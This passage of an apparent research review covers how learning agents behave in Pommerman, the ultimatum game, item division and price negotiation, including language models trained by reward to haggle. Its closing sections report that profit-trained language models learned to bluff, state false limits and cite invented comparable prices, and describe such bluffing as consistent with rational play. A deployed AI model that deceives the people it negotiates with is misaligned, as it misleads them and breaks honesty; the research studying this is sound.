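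Singh, Dhull and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Gaming Pommerman*, describe a more extreme case from a student project. They used DQN, which replaces the table in Q-learning with a neural network, and tested their agent against three copies of SimpleAgent. The agent looked for a corner between two walls and waited there for the others to eliminate themselves. It scored −1 in all five test games, so there is no sign that hiding helped, though five games are too few to show how often it succeeds.

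Passive play in Pommerman can have other causes. In *CATArena* (2025), language models wrote programs to play the game, and almost all of the programs were ineffective. Two stood still, one moved to a better position and then stopped, and one wandered at random. These programs had not learned from rewards, so they could not have learned to stop placing bombs. Their play also reflects the abilities of language models in 2025.

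### Whether hiding can be a best response

The answer depends partly on how the game scores a draw, which usually happens when both sides still have players after 800 steps. Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor (2019) report in *Action Guidance with MCTS for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the simulator gives −1 for a draw, the same as for a loss. Gao and colleagues scored a draw as 0 in their training. Competition organisers replay drawn games, if necessary with walls that close in, so a player cannot hide indefinitely.

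Suppose that a player can either hide and be certain of a draw, or use bombs, win with probability s and otherwise lose. Bombing has an expected score of

s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1

If a draw scores −1, bombing is better than hiding whenever there is any chance of winning. If a draw scores 0, bombing is better only when that chance, s, is above one half. A player that must survive eight bombs would then need a risk of dying below 1 − 0.5^(1/8), or about 8 per cent, per bomb, even if survival guaranteed a win. Scoring draws as 0 therefore gives an unskilled player a good reason to hide.

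Discounting can have a similar effect when a draw scores −1. Kartal and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, so at the start of a game, a draw 800 steps later is worth −0.45 and a death after ten steps is worth −0.99. Training therefore favours an agent that hides until the draw over one that dies early, although both score −1.

A best response has to do at least as well as every available policy, including skilled ones, so the best choice for a beginner does not settle the question. The table uses results from Meisheri and colleagues to compare three teams against the same opponents, agents trained only to copy SimpleAgent, in up to 1,000 games each. The last two columns convert the results into average scores, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

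| Team | Won | Lost | Drew | Average score if a draw is 0 | Average score if a draw is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Never places bombs** | 14.9% | 1.1% | 84.0% | 0.14 | −0.70 |
| **Places bombs** | 14.5% | 10.8% | 74.7% | 0.04 | −0.71 |
| **Places bombs and follows two added rules** | 71.3% | 9.9% | 18.8% | 0.61 | 0.43 |

One of the added rules blocks moves that would take a player into an explosion. The other makes a few moves for a player that is stuck in one place or moving back and forth.

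Without the rules, the team that placed bombs won about as often as the team that never did, and it lost ten times as often. With the rules, it won 71 per cent of its games, so hiding was not a best response to these opponents under either scoring system. But an agent that had not yet learned what the rules supply gained no advantage from placing bombs. Avoiding bombs was reasonable given the agent's other skills, but it also kept the agent from improving those skills.

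Hiding does better against opponents that make mistakes. Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues report in *Skynet* (2019) that an agent can fairly easily be trained to beat SimpleAgent without placing any bombs. The agent stands diagonally next to SimpleAgent, which then gets stuck on its own bomb. The trick does not work against other kinds of opponents. Players can also attack with bombs that others have placed. An agent in *Continual Match Based Training in Pommerman* (2018) learned to kick an opponent's bomb back towards that opponent. To do this, it first had to find an upgrade that allows kicking, hidden behind a wooden wall.

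### What got agents to place bombs

The most direct remedy is to make bombs less dangerous while the agent is learning. Gao and colleagues, in their work on the odds of survival, wrote a program that removes any action that would leave the agent with no way to escape an explosion. They trained agents with and without this program against opponents that never moved. After five days, the agents without it had won no games, while those with it learned to win. The agents that learned to win had trained only against motionless opponents, but they also won 40 to 43 per cent of their games against three copies of SimpleAgent. A player equal in strength to SimpleAgent would win about 25 per cent.

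Meisheri and colleagues trained a second agent from the same imitation network using a curriculum, which starts with easier opponents. The agent first faced opponents that stood still, then a version of SimpleAgent that could not place bombs, and finally the full version. The researchers also removed its teammate at the start of each game, so that the agent received no reward for the teammate's kills. This agent kept placing bombs. With the two added rules, it beat SimpleAgent in 77.8 per cent of games, slightly more than the 75.6 per cent for the original imitation network with the same rules.

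Examples of good play can also help. When Singh and colleagues added demonstrations to their DQN agent's training, it explored the board and placed bombs, though it still scored −1 in four of five games. An agent that only imitated SimpleAgent was the last survivor in about a quarter of its games. *Backplay* (2018) started its agent near the end of a recorded game, where a win was only a few moves away, then from earlier positions as training went on. The agent received 1 for a win and −1 for any other result, and it won 416 of 1,000 games on ten maps it had never seen.

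Kartal and colleagues took their examples from a planner, a program that simulates possible moves before choosing one. They used a smaller board with two players. In one of the 24 processes that gathered experience for the agent, the planner chose the moves, and the agent learned to imitate them while also learning from its own games. This agent learned faster than one trained without a planner and did better against a rule-based opponent.

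The planner was a poor attacker. Against an opponent that never moved, it won 88 games, lost 4 and drew 108. It seems to have helped the agent learn by showing it how to stay alive. The agent also learned better from a planner that simulated 75 games before each move than from one that simulated 150, probably because the first produced examples faster.

Huynh, Cao and Wu (2024), in *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman*, paid their agent to place bombs. It earned 0.005 for each bomb and 0.1 for each upgrade it picked up, but the bonus shrank as it became better at killing opponents. Its reward at each step was

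r = αe + (1 − α)R, with α = 1 − tanh(1.2x)

where e is the bonus, R is the reward from the game itself and x is the average number of opponents killed per game, from 0 to 2. At x = 0, α is 1, so the agent earns only the bonus and loses nothing by blowing itself up. At x = 1, α is about 0.17, and at x = 2 it is about 0.02.

The researchers also tried reducing the bonus on a fixed schedule. Both versions learned to beat opponents that stood still, and both got worse when they moved on to opponents that dodged. In the first version, the drop in kills raised the bonus again, which encouraged the agent to keep placing bombs, and its performance recovered. The version with the fixed schedule never got past the opponents that dodged. Huynh and colleagues note that a better schedule might have worked, but finding one would have required tuning by hand.

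After this stage, the bonus had faded to almost nothing, and the agent trained against other agents with only the game's own rewards. It did not go back to hiding. By the end it won 98.85 per cent of its games against SimpleAgent and 96.23 per cent against the Skynet agent, which had come second among learning agents in a 2018 competition. It still lost most of its games against programs that search ahead or communicate with their teammates, winning 30 per cent against one of them and less than 9 per cent against each of the others.

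These findings reflect the learning methods available at the time. A2C dates from 2016, PPO from 2017 and V-MPO from 2019, and most of the Pommerman experiments were run in 2018 and 2019. Johanson and colleagues expected later methods to make progress in Fruit Market without changes to the environment, and hoped future agents would discover trade with simpler actions such as giving and dropping. But a newer algorithm is not always necessary. Huynh and colleagues trained their 2024 agent with PPO, which agents had also used when they unlearned bombing in 2019.

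## Reinforcement learners in the ultimatum game and in dividing items

An apple farmer in Fruit Market that refuses a poor offer can look for a better one, so it is hard to say what a rational farmer would accept. The ultimatum game avoids this difficulty because it has only two players and one offer. Game theory makes a clear prediction about how rational players will play it, but simple learners often learn to play differently. Longer negotiations over a pool of items can turn into an ultimatum game on their last turn.

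### The game and its rational solution

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If it refuses, both get nothing.

Backward induction finds the subgame-perfect equilibrium by solving the last decision first. Suppose there are ten coins and the proposer has to offer between one and nine. The responder earns the offered coins by accepting and nothing by refusing, so it should accept every offer. A proposer that expects this does best by offering one coin and keeping nine.

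The game has many other Nash equilibria. Suppose the responder insists on at least four coins and the proposer offers four. The proposer would earn nothing by offering less and would keep fewer coins by offering more. The responder already receives four, so lowering its minimum would gain it nothing. The same reasoning works for any offer from one to nine. Subgame perfection rules out the equilibria with higher offers because they depend on the responder's threat to refuse money.

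Insisting on at least four coins is weakly dominated, meaning that it never earns more than accepting every offer and earns less when an offer is below four. If proposers have stopped making low offers, a responder loses nothing by being willing to refuse them, and it has no experience that would teach it to accept them.

### Why responders learn slowly

The two players lose very different amounts when they make a mistake. The table shows average earnings in the ten-coin game against a beginner that chooses its offer or minimum at random.

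| Number of coins | Proposer's average from offering this many | Responder's average from insisting on at least this many |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| **2** | 1.78 | 4.89 |
| **3** | 2.33 | 4.67 |
| **4** | 2.67 | 4.33 |
| **5** | 2.78 | 3.89 |

A proposer that offers one coin instead of five loses almost two thirds of its earnings, because most responders refuse such a low offer early in training. A responder that insists on two coins instead of one loses only 2 per cent of its earnings. Proposers therefore learn to raise their offers long before responders learn to accept a single coin. As low offers become rarer, the responder's loss shrinks further, and learning may stop.

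Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, simulated this ten-coin game with a simple learning rule. Each player keeps a number, called a propensity, for each of its nine strategies. After each round, the player adds its payoff to the propensity of the strategy it used. It chooses each strategy with a probability proportional to that strategy's propensity. In one version of the rule, a player permanently drops any strategy whose probability falls below 1 per cent.

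Roth and Erev ran this version 100 times from random starting propensities. After 100,000 rounds, one coin was the most common offer in only five runs. Four coins was the most common offer in 23 runs, more runs than any other amount.

Of the ten runs described in detail, four had settled on a single offer by then. In one, the proposer offered four coins and the responder usually refused anything less, which is a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one. In another, the proposer offered three coins although the responder would have accepted two, which is neither kind of equilibrium. The proposer had dropped the lower offer earlier in training and could not try it again, so the higher offer was an artefact of learning. A third run ended similarly.

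The fourth run reached a Nash equilibrium at three coins and then drifted out of it. The proposer no longer offered less than three, so nothing reinforced the responder's tendency to refuse lower offers. By round 100,000, the responder's chance of refusing two coins had fallen to 11 per cent. The proposer would then have earned 7.1 coins on average by offering two, instead of 7 by offering three, but it had stopped making that offer.

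The same rule came much closer to subgame-perfect play in two other games. In one, several buyers bid for a single object, and their bids quickly rose to the highest possible price. In the other, two players contribute to a shared good and only the larger contribution counts. In subgame-perfect play, the first player contributes nothing and leaves the second to contribute. By round 300, the first player did so with a probability above 90 per cent in the median run. The second player learned more slowly, partly because its payoffs were small, according to Roth and Erev. The failure in the ultimatum game therefore depends on that game's payoffs as well as on the learning rule.

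People also avoid the subgame-perfect offer. In the experiments that Roth and Erev modelled, subjects in four countries played ten rounds against different opponents for 1,000 tokens. In the first round, the most common demand was 500 in every country. By the tenth, it was still 500 in the United States and Slovenia but had risen to 600 in Israel. Simulations that started from each country's first-round behaviour diverged in much the same way.

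### The medium run and the very long run

Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, studied whole populations of proposers and responders instead of individual learners. The sum was 40 units and the smallest offer was 1. If xᵢ is the share of proposers that offer i, it changes at the rate

xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄)

where πᵢ is the average payoff from offering i and π̄ is the average across all proposers. Offers that do better than average therefore spread. A matching equation applies to the responders. These replicator equations approximate the long-run behaviour of certain simple learning rules.

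Gale and colleagues then added noise by having a small fraction of each population mistake the game for another one and learn to play at random. The table shows the offer that almost all proposers eventually made when every strategy started out equally common.

| Noise in the two populations | Final offer out of 40 |
|---|---|
| **Responders ten times noisier** | 9 |
| **Equal** | 7 |
| **Proposers ten times noisier** | 2 or 3 |
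| **Proposers 100 times noisier** | 1 |

Noisy proposers keep making a few low offers, and responders that refuse them lose the money offered, which pushes responders towards accepting. Noise among responders has the opposite effect, because it keeps producing new responders that refuse low offers. If enough of them refuse, proposers do better by offering more.

A smaller version of the game gives the exact condition. The proposer can make a high offer, which gives both players 2, or a low one, which gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if the responder accepts. When a fraction y of responders accept low offers, a low offer earns 3y on average. The high offer is better if

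3y < 2, or y < 2/3

High offers pay proposers more than low ones if more than a third of responders refuse low offers. Random noise pulls responders towards an even split between accepting and refusing, which is above that threshold. Gale and colleagues prove that an outcome with high offers can survive very small amounts of noise if responders are more than about 5.8 times as noisy as proposers. If an accepted low offer paid the proposer 5 instead of 3, high offers would pay more only if over 60% of responders refused low ones. An even split would fall short of this, and the population would reach the subgame-perfect equilibrium.

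Gale and colleagues expect responders to be noisier than proposers because players take less care when less is at stake, and near the subgame-perfect equilibrium a responder has only 1 unit out of 40 to lose. When they made each population's noise depend on its stakes, proposers settled on an offer of 9 in all 16 settings they tried, and hardly any responder then refused an offer. This outcome is close to a Nash equilibrium, so neither side loses much by its choices even though play departs from subgame perfection.

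The final offer depends on the kind of noise, so the figure of 9 has no special meaning. It also depends on the starting point. With stake-dependent noise, populations in which every responder initially accepted every offer ended up at the minimum offer.

The result can also depend on how long learning continues. In the medium run, the populations that started with every strategy equally common soon reached offers of about a fifth of the sum, whatever the noise level. Some later fell to the minimum offer. Gale and colleagues also consider an "ultralong" run, in which rare shocks knock a population from one equilibrium to another. They expect populations to end up at the subgame-perfect equilibrium eventually, but think this would take too long to matter in laboratory experiments.

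Roth and Erev reached a similar view by comparing versions of their learning rule. One version never drops a strategy, because part of each reward reinforces neighbouring strategies. Another adds gradual forgetting, which reduces the propensity to play each strategy by 0.1 per cent per round so that recent payoffs keep their influence. These versions behaved much like the original for about the first 10,000 rounds. After 100,000 rounds, the most common offer in the version with forgetting was two coins in 80 of 100 runs and one coin in 12. It reached the subgame-perfect offer of one coin in all five runs that continued to a million rounds, but the versions without forgetting did not. A pattern seen in a simulation of a few thousand rounds could therefore be temporary.

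### Q-learners that meet repeatedly

In *Decoding fairness*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained two Q-learners to play the ultimatum game with each other for at least 100 million rounds. The players took turns as proposer, and each had one Q-table for proposing and another for responding. The proposer could offer a low share, half or a high share, and the responder chose one of the same three amounts as the minimum it would accept. Each table had nine rows, one for each combination of offer and minimum in the previous round.

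In the main experiments, the low share was 0.3 and the high share 0.8. The players usually settled on even offers when they learned slowly (a low learning rate α) and weighted later rewards heavily (a high discount factor γ). At α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, they used the even split in most runs and the low split in the rest.

Zheng and colleagues describe two phases of learning. During the first 60,000 rounds or so, the players abandoned combinations that led to refusals, along with overgenerous offers. Three combinations remained:

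- an even offer to a responder that insists on half
- a low offer to a responder that accepts it
- an even offer to a responder that would have accepted less.

In the second phase, proposers learned that they could offer undemanding responders less, so the third combination disappeared. A responder that received low offers sometimes tried demanding half. If the proposer raised its offer, the pair settled on the even split. If not, the responder went back to accepting the low share. Pairs rarely changed after that, even though each player still chose at random 1 per cent of the time.

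When γ was low, responders had little reason to hold out, and the pairs settled on low offers. When both α and γ were high, recent rounds kept overwriting what the players had learned, and their behaviour became unstable. When α was high and γ was low, responders accepted almost anything, while proposers chose more or less at random. Low offers would have earned these proposers more, so they were not playing a best response.

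Zheng and colleagues contrast the even split with the standard prediction of a minimal offer. That prediction is for a single round, but their players met repeatedly and remembered the previous round. Suppose, for simplicity, that the roles are fixed and that a single refusal permanently raises the offer from a low share l to one half. The refusal costs the responder l once and gains it 0.5 − l in every later round. It pays if

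(0.5 − l) γ/(1 − γ) > l

which simplifies to γ > 2l. The table compares this condition with what the players did at γ = 0.9.

| Low share | Refusing pays if γ is above | Even offers and minimums after training |
|---|---|---|
| **0.10** | 0.2 | Nearly all |
| **0.25** | 0.5 | About 80% |
| **0.45** | 0.9 | About half |

The even split became less common as the reward for holding out shrank, as expected of players that respond to long-term incentives. An even split is also a Nash equilibrium of the single round, since a proposer that offers less to a responder insisting on half gets nothing. In the repeated game, it can also be a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the players are patient. An even split alone is therefore not evidence of irrational play, though only a best-response test could show that a particular pair was in equilibrium.

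Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, describe a related experiment in which many players on a grid learned whether to raise, lower or keep their current offers and minimums. They reached fairer divisions than players that copied successful neighbours, and a low α and a high γ again generally made divisions fairer. The same settings produce trust in a game where one player decides whether to invest money with another, who can return part of the gains or keep everything. The review cautions that other learning models may reproduce the same patterns, so a match with human behaviour does not show that people learn this way.

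### Dividing a pool of items

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of neural-network agents to divide up to five each of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent received its own values for the items but not its partner's. The agents took turns proposing a division, and either could end the negotiation by accepting the other's last proposal. If they reached the turn limit without a deal, both got nothing.

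The researchers first set the limit at ten turns. The agent that moved first could then wait until turn nine and make a lopsided offer. With only turn ten left, its partner could not make a counter-offer and would get nothing by refusing, so accepting was its best response. This play follows backward induction, because the last two turns are an ultimatum game with the first agent as proposer.

Cao and colleagues removed this advantage by setting a random limit of between four and ten turns for each negotiation, so an agent that waited risked losing everything. They tested selfish agents, which were rewarded only for their own items. When these agents could exchange both proposals and free-form messages, they used all ten turns on average under the fixed limit and obtained 76 per cent of the largest possible joint reward. Under the random limit, they took 3.4 turns and obtained 87 per cent.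 When selfish agents exchanged only proposals under the random limit, the two sides did about equally well.

A simpler game suggests why a random ending leads to more equal shares. Suppose two agents take turns proposing how to divide one unit, and after each refusal the negotiation continues with probability p. If a proposer can secure a share v, a responder that refuses can expect pv, because it will probably be the next proposer. The current proposer has to leave it that much, so

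v = 1 − pv, which gives v = 1/(1 + p)

At p = 0.9, the proposer gets 53 per cent and the responder 47 per cent, so the agents' more equal division may also be equilibrium play. The comparison is approximate, because the agents did not know each other's values and never had more than ten turns. Cao and colleagues also did not calculate an equilibrium for their game.

The free-form messages were strings of up to six symbols with no fixed meaning. They did not bind the sender, and the receiver could not check them. In one experiment, agents could see only these messages, and their proposals stayed hidden until someone accepted. Selfish agents mostly repeated a single symbol and proposed taking all the items for themselves. During training, one agent would take everything for a while, then the other would. Their joint reward was 75 per cent of the maximum, about the same as the 77 per cent for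 selfish agents that could not communicate.

Cao and colleagues checked whether the messages meant anything by training a classifier to predict the agents' hidden values from them. When the agents were selfish, the classifier was right 21 per cent of the time for the first agent and 25 per cent for the second, close to the 20 per cent expected by chance. When each agent received the sum of both agents' rewards, the classifier identified the second agent's values 81 per cent of the time, and the pair obtained 99 per cent of the maximum total reward.

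The selfish agents' failure to use messages is consistent with equilibrium. If one agent's messages contain no information, the other loses nothing by ignoring them, and the first then gains nothing by making them informative. Cao and colleagues cite Crawford and Sobel's classic finding that such messages convey nothing once the two sides' interests differ enough. Cao and colleagues suspect that selfish agents might learn to communicate if the same partners met repeatedly and could punish lies.

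Noukhovitch and colleagues report in *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) that one agent can learn to accept every offer. Its partner's best response is then to demand as much as the rules allow. Accepting even a tiny share is rational if refusing would end the negotiation, but accepting every offer departs from equilibrium if the agent could make a counter-offer that its partner would take.

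An agent can also receive a small share because it is cautious about risk. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Bargaining under Risk and Asymmetric Information*, Schmid, Belzner and colleagues had two agents divide a grid by walking over its cells. Each agent's share was the fraction of cells it had covered, but both received −1 if either stepped on a cell the other had already claimed. Some agents judged actions by their worst likely outcomes instead of their average outcome. More cautious agents tended to get smaller shares, as bargaining theory predicts for players that are more afraid of a failed deal.

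### Refusing a deal to get a better one

In *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chang (2020) trained one neural network to make offers and another to accept or refuse them. The networks bargained over three goods whose value fell by 5 per cent each round. At first, the second network accepted almost any deal that gave it something. After about 1,600 rounds of training, it began to let negotiations fail, and both networks' rewards dropped to −1. The first network then started to make fairer offers.

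Chang describes this as a non-credible threat, one that a perfectly rational player would not carry out. Refusing a deal with any positive value in the last round of a negotiation departs from subgame-perfect play. It also differs from the equilibria of Gale and colleagues, where responders are willing to refuse low offers but hardly ever receive them. A responder that turns down its last chance of a deal gives up the deal's value each time, so it is not playing a best response within that negotiation. It can still benefit later, because its partner learns from the failure and offers more.

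The second network may not have learned to threaten. Chang found that agents bargaining against a deadline sometimes miss it by holding out for more. The failed negotiations could have begun as the same mistake and then happened to improve the offers.

Chang also tested a simpler game in which a player could offer either half of the total or a tenth of it. In one version, the total shrank by 10 per cent each round. The second player learned to refuse the first player's offer, and the first player learned to accept the second's. This delay can be rational when only these two offers are allowed, although Chang argues that perfectly rational players would have agreed immediately. Chang's example has six rounds, and the second player makes the final offer. Working backwards from that offer shows that the second player should refuse even half of the total in round one, because in round two it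 can take 90 per cent of what remains, or 81 per cent of the original total. The first player should then accept its tenth, since waiting would bring it less.

In another version, the total grew by 30 per cent each round, and the players waited until almost the end of the 20 rounds. Chang interprets this as cooperation prevailing over rationality and compares it to the centipede game. In that game, two players take turns deciding whether to let a sum grow or to stop and take most of it. Backward induction predicts that the first player will stop at once, because each player expects the other to stop in the next round.

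But a player in the centipede game can end the game alone, while a bargainer needs the other side to accept. A responder that would get a tenth of the total now can get a tenth of a larger total by waiting, so it should refuse low offers until the last round. The proposer also does better by waiting than by giving away half early. Backward induction therefore predicts late agreement in this version. The final offers fit the prediction less well, because the first player offered an even split in the last round 53 per cent of the time, although a rational responder would have accepted a tenth.

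## Language models trained to haggle over a price

Unlike the bargaining agents described so far, which started from scratch, a language model has already learned to write fluent, agreeable text before anyone trains it to bargain. It tends to make a first offer close to its limit and settle quickly. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for buying cheaply. The model first learned to make very low offers, then failed to reach a deal in many negotiations, and eventually made frequent deals at low prices. This unproductive period ended during training, unlike the apple farmers' silence in Fruit Market.

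### The buyer, the seller and the reward

The buyer was Qwen3-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. It bargained over 802 Amazon products in training and 128 in testing. Each product came with a budget that only the buyer knew and a cost that only the seller knew. The buyer moved first and could send at most six messages, each containing private reasoning, a remark to the seller and a formal action such as an offer of $35.

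The seller was an untrained copy of the same model, and the software stopped it from selling below cost. Because only the buyer learned, the rational benchmark is a best response to this seller.

If the two agreed on a price P, the buyer's reward was

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

where B is its budget and C the seller's cost. When the budget exceeds the cost, the reward runs from 0 for paying the whole budget to 1 for paying only the cost. When the cost exceeds the budget, every possible deal has a negative reward. Ending without a deal earned 0, and an offer above the budget or a badly formatted message earned −1.

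In each training iteration, the buyer negotiated eight times over each of 64 products. The training method, GRPO, reinforces attempts that earn more than the average for the same product and discourages those that earn less. Besides the reward, Liu and colleagues tracked the opening offer as a fraction of the budget, the share of feasible deals that the buyer closed, the length of negotiations, and the share of the available gain, B − C, that the buyer captured in successful deals.

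### Greed, deadlock and concession

The untrained buyer gave the seller almost all of the gain from a deal. In one example, it had $56 to spend on a cologne with a list price of $70 and a cost of $23.24. It opened at $50, and when the seller refused, it offered $56 and said this was its maximum. The seller accepted, so the buyer's reward was 0, the same as for no deal.

A buyer that pays its whole budget loses nothing by risking a refusal. During iterations 0 to 12, called the greed phase, opening offers fell steeply and the buyer's share of the gain rose. A penalty of −1 almost eliminated offers above the budget within the first few iterations.

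Between iterations 12 and 20, the buyer's opening offers were so low that the seller often never agreed. The deal rate fell to its lowest of the run, and negotiations grew longer. The average reward levelled off because a few very cheap deals made up for the failed negotiations.

Between iterations 20 and 30, the buyer conceded more. Its opening offers rose slightly, the deal rate recovered and the reward began to climb again. The training method partly explains the change, because it compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same product. When most attempts earn almost nothing, a failed negotiation earns close to the average, so training barely discourages it. Once other attempts earn 0.5 or more, the same failure falls well below the average and training discourages it more strongly.

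In the fourth phase, from iteration 30 to 60, opening offers fell again, but this time the deal rate stayed at about 90 per cent. Liu and colleagues credit the buyer's growing skill at persuasion. They did not test a buyer that could send only prices, so better-timed concessions could explain some or all of the improvement. In the cologne example, the trained buyer offered $10, $25 and then $30, which the seller accepted.

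These are the results on the test products, against the same seller:

| | Untrained buyer | Trained buyer |
|---|---|---|
| **Average reward** | 0.01 | 0.77 |
| **Negotiations ending in a deal** | 73% | 92% |
| **Share of the gain in successful deals** | 24% | 84% |
| **Rate of offers above budget** | 10.4% | 0.1% |

### When a sure deal beats a lower offer

The cologne also shows why greed pays at first and concession pays later. Suppose the buyer can certainly get some moderate price M, or can hold out for $25 and risk ending with nothing. If the chance of getting $25 is p, holding out is better when

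p(56 − 25) > 56 − M

The seller's cost cancels out, so the buyer needs to know only its own budget and how the seller is likely to react.

| Price the buyer can be sure of | Reward at that price | Chance of success that makes holding out for $25 worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| **$56** | 0 | Any chance at all |
| **$50** | 0.18 | Above 19% |
| **$35** | 0.64 | Above 68% |
| **$30** | 0.79 | Above 84% |

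If the seller accepts $25 half the time, holding out for that price earns the buyer 0.47 on average, which is better than a sure deal at $50 but worse than one at $35. As the buyer learns to get moderate prices reliably, gambling on very low ones becomes less attractive.

The calculation treats holding out as a single gamble, but the buyer had six messages, so it could open low and raise its offer before they ran out, as the trained buyer did. A low opening offer can therefore be part of a best response. The buyer's mistake during the deadlock was failing to concede in time, since it later earned much more from the same seller.

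### Training that took a different course

In July 2026, much the same group trained a seller instead (Liu, Chen and colleagues, *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*). The seller faced three frozen copies of the earlier study's trained buyer at once and had seven messages to divide among them. Its reward was 0 for selling at cost or making no deal, 1 for selling at the list price or above, and −1 for offering to sell below cost.

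Training again went through phases, but without a deadlock. In the first 12 steps, the seller stopped offering to sell at a loss, which it had been doing in about a quarter of negotiations. From step 12 to 30, its deal rate rose from 46 to 62 per cent, although for most of that time it captured only about 7 per cent of the available gain per deal. After step 30, its share of the gain rose to 68 per cent. It also learned to find the buyer with the largest budget, and by the end 97 per cent of its deals were with that buyer.

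Like the untrained buyer, this seller had little to lose by holding out, because its early deals were worth almost nothing. It did not become greedy first, possibly because high prices rarely worked, though no experiment tested this explanation. The buyers had already learned to bargain hard, and the software made them open at 25 to 30 per cent of the list price.

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) found that reward training can make a model less demanding. They first trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate synthetic negotiations, after which the models roughly doubled their share of the gain but closed deals less often. Reward training against a fixed, stronger model then led them to close deals more often but take a smaller share. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which did not distinguish sensible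 refusals from acceptances of loss-making deals.

Reward training may also fail to make a model bargain greedily. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, August 2026) describes SocialRL, a method for training a model with 4 billion parameters on six kinds of negotiation. In a task based on Craigslist listings, reward training alone did not improve the buyer, an exploration failure like the one in Pommerman. The untrained model opened below its target price in only 3 per cent of negotiations, so it had little chance to learn that low offers could work. Training it to imitate example negotiations raised this figure to 71 per cent, and reward training then raised it to 78 per cent.

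### How untrained models compare with equilibrium

Language models depart from rational bargaining in some ways even before any reward training. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language models not specially trained to bargain. A buyer with private information about demand negotiated the quantity and total payment for an order. The benchmark was a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each player acts optimally given its beliefs and updates those beliefs from the other's moves.

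The models agreed in 98.9 per cent of negotiations but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. When later deals were worth less, the models lost 21 to 34 per cent of the total possible gain through delay. The least capable of three groups of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, while the most capable group never did. Accepting a loss is a clear mistake because refusing would have earned zero.

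Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, found a more surprising departure in a game where a buyer and a seller exchange messages and name prices simultaneously for up to six rounds. They trade at the midpoint of the two prices as soon as the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In some negotiations, one agent knew both sides' limits, while the other knew only its own limit and the range containing its opponent's.

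Theory predicts that the informed agent can get most of the gain, but in all five models tested, the uninformed agent got more. The table gives the uninformed agent's share for two of the models, each playing against itself.

| | Uninformed buyer | Uninformed seller |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 70% | 68% |
| **Qwen3.5-9B** | 58% | 64% |

When both agents knew everything, the split was much closer to even. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed agent opens with a demanding price and the informed agent concedes towards it. The informed agent could have ignored what it knew about its opponent's limit, so that knowledge cannot have forced it into a worse deal. The researchers did not compute best responses, so we don't know how much it could have gained.

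Reward training can reverse this pattern. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, as an informed seller against an uninformed buyer that was not trained. One of the two training methods cut the buyer's average gain from 63 per cent of the total available to slightly below zero. The buyer was now accepting prices that were, on average, above its own limit.

### Where bluffing comes from

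Hua and colleagues report that their Craigslist buyer learned to bluff. Some of its messages cited prices of comparable items, which the task had not supplied. References to the market appeared in 3.7 per cent of the untrained buyer's messages and in 29.6 per cent after it had imitated example negotiations. This increase came before reward training, so reward did not cause it. The untrained buyer also revealed its target price in more than half of its messages, but it nearly stopped doing so after imitation. Reward training then led it to use firm language, such as "final offer", more often.

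Language models can also make misleading claims without being trained to bargain. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate honesty from 0, for outright lies, to 4, for complete openness even against the agent's own interest. A score of 2 meant withholding information without misleading. Five models with no bargaining training averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 as informed agents. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B for profit, with a reward that depended only on the price and on whether there was a deal. Its honesty score fell by about 0.35 points as an informed buyer and by 0.44 to 0.72 as an informed seller.

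Both patterns appear in the cologne negotiation. The untrained seller wrote that it could not go below $30, although its cost was $23.24. The trained buyer wrote "I can go no higher" when it offered $30, with $26 of its budget left. Before training, the buyer had told the seller its true limit.

Bluffing of this kind is consistent with rational play, since a false claim that lowers the price and brings no penalty can be part of a best response. It works only if the claim influences the other side. In its private reasoning before accepting $30, the seller noted that the buyer had capped its offer.

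### Whether the deadlock passes by itself

Liu and colleagues describe a single training run. Their error margins come from repeated tests of the trained buyer and do not show how much the outcome would vary if training were repeated, so another run might have a longer deadlock or none.

A more serious limit is that the seller's policy stayed the same however often the buyer refused, so moderate offers kept working and the buyer could always return to them. A seller that was also learning might have responded to low offers by conceding less, or it might have given in, as the first network did in Chang's experiments when its partner let negotiations fail. With both sides learning, either could have a reason to wait for the other to concede.

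Some of the failures returned even when the trained buyer faced a different fixed seller. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 played the seller, the buyer closed 75 per cent of negotiations instead of 92 per cent. When the original seller model was instructed to refuse almost every offer, the buyer closed 40 per cent. These failures may have been partly worthwhile, because the buyer still earned more than any other model tested against the same sellers. Against the GPT-5.4 seller, its average reward was 0.41, compared with 0.18 for a GPT-5.4 buyer that closed 91 per cent of negotiations.

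The closest evidence on bargaining where both sides learn comes from Miceli-Barone and colleagues, who also trained Qwen3-8B by self-play, with one model learning both roles. When information was incomplete, the trained pair closed fewer deals than the untrained pair. In one condition with an uninformed seller, the pair's combined gain fell from 90 per cent of what was available before training to 83 per cent after.

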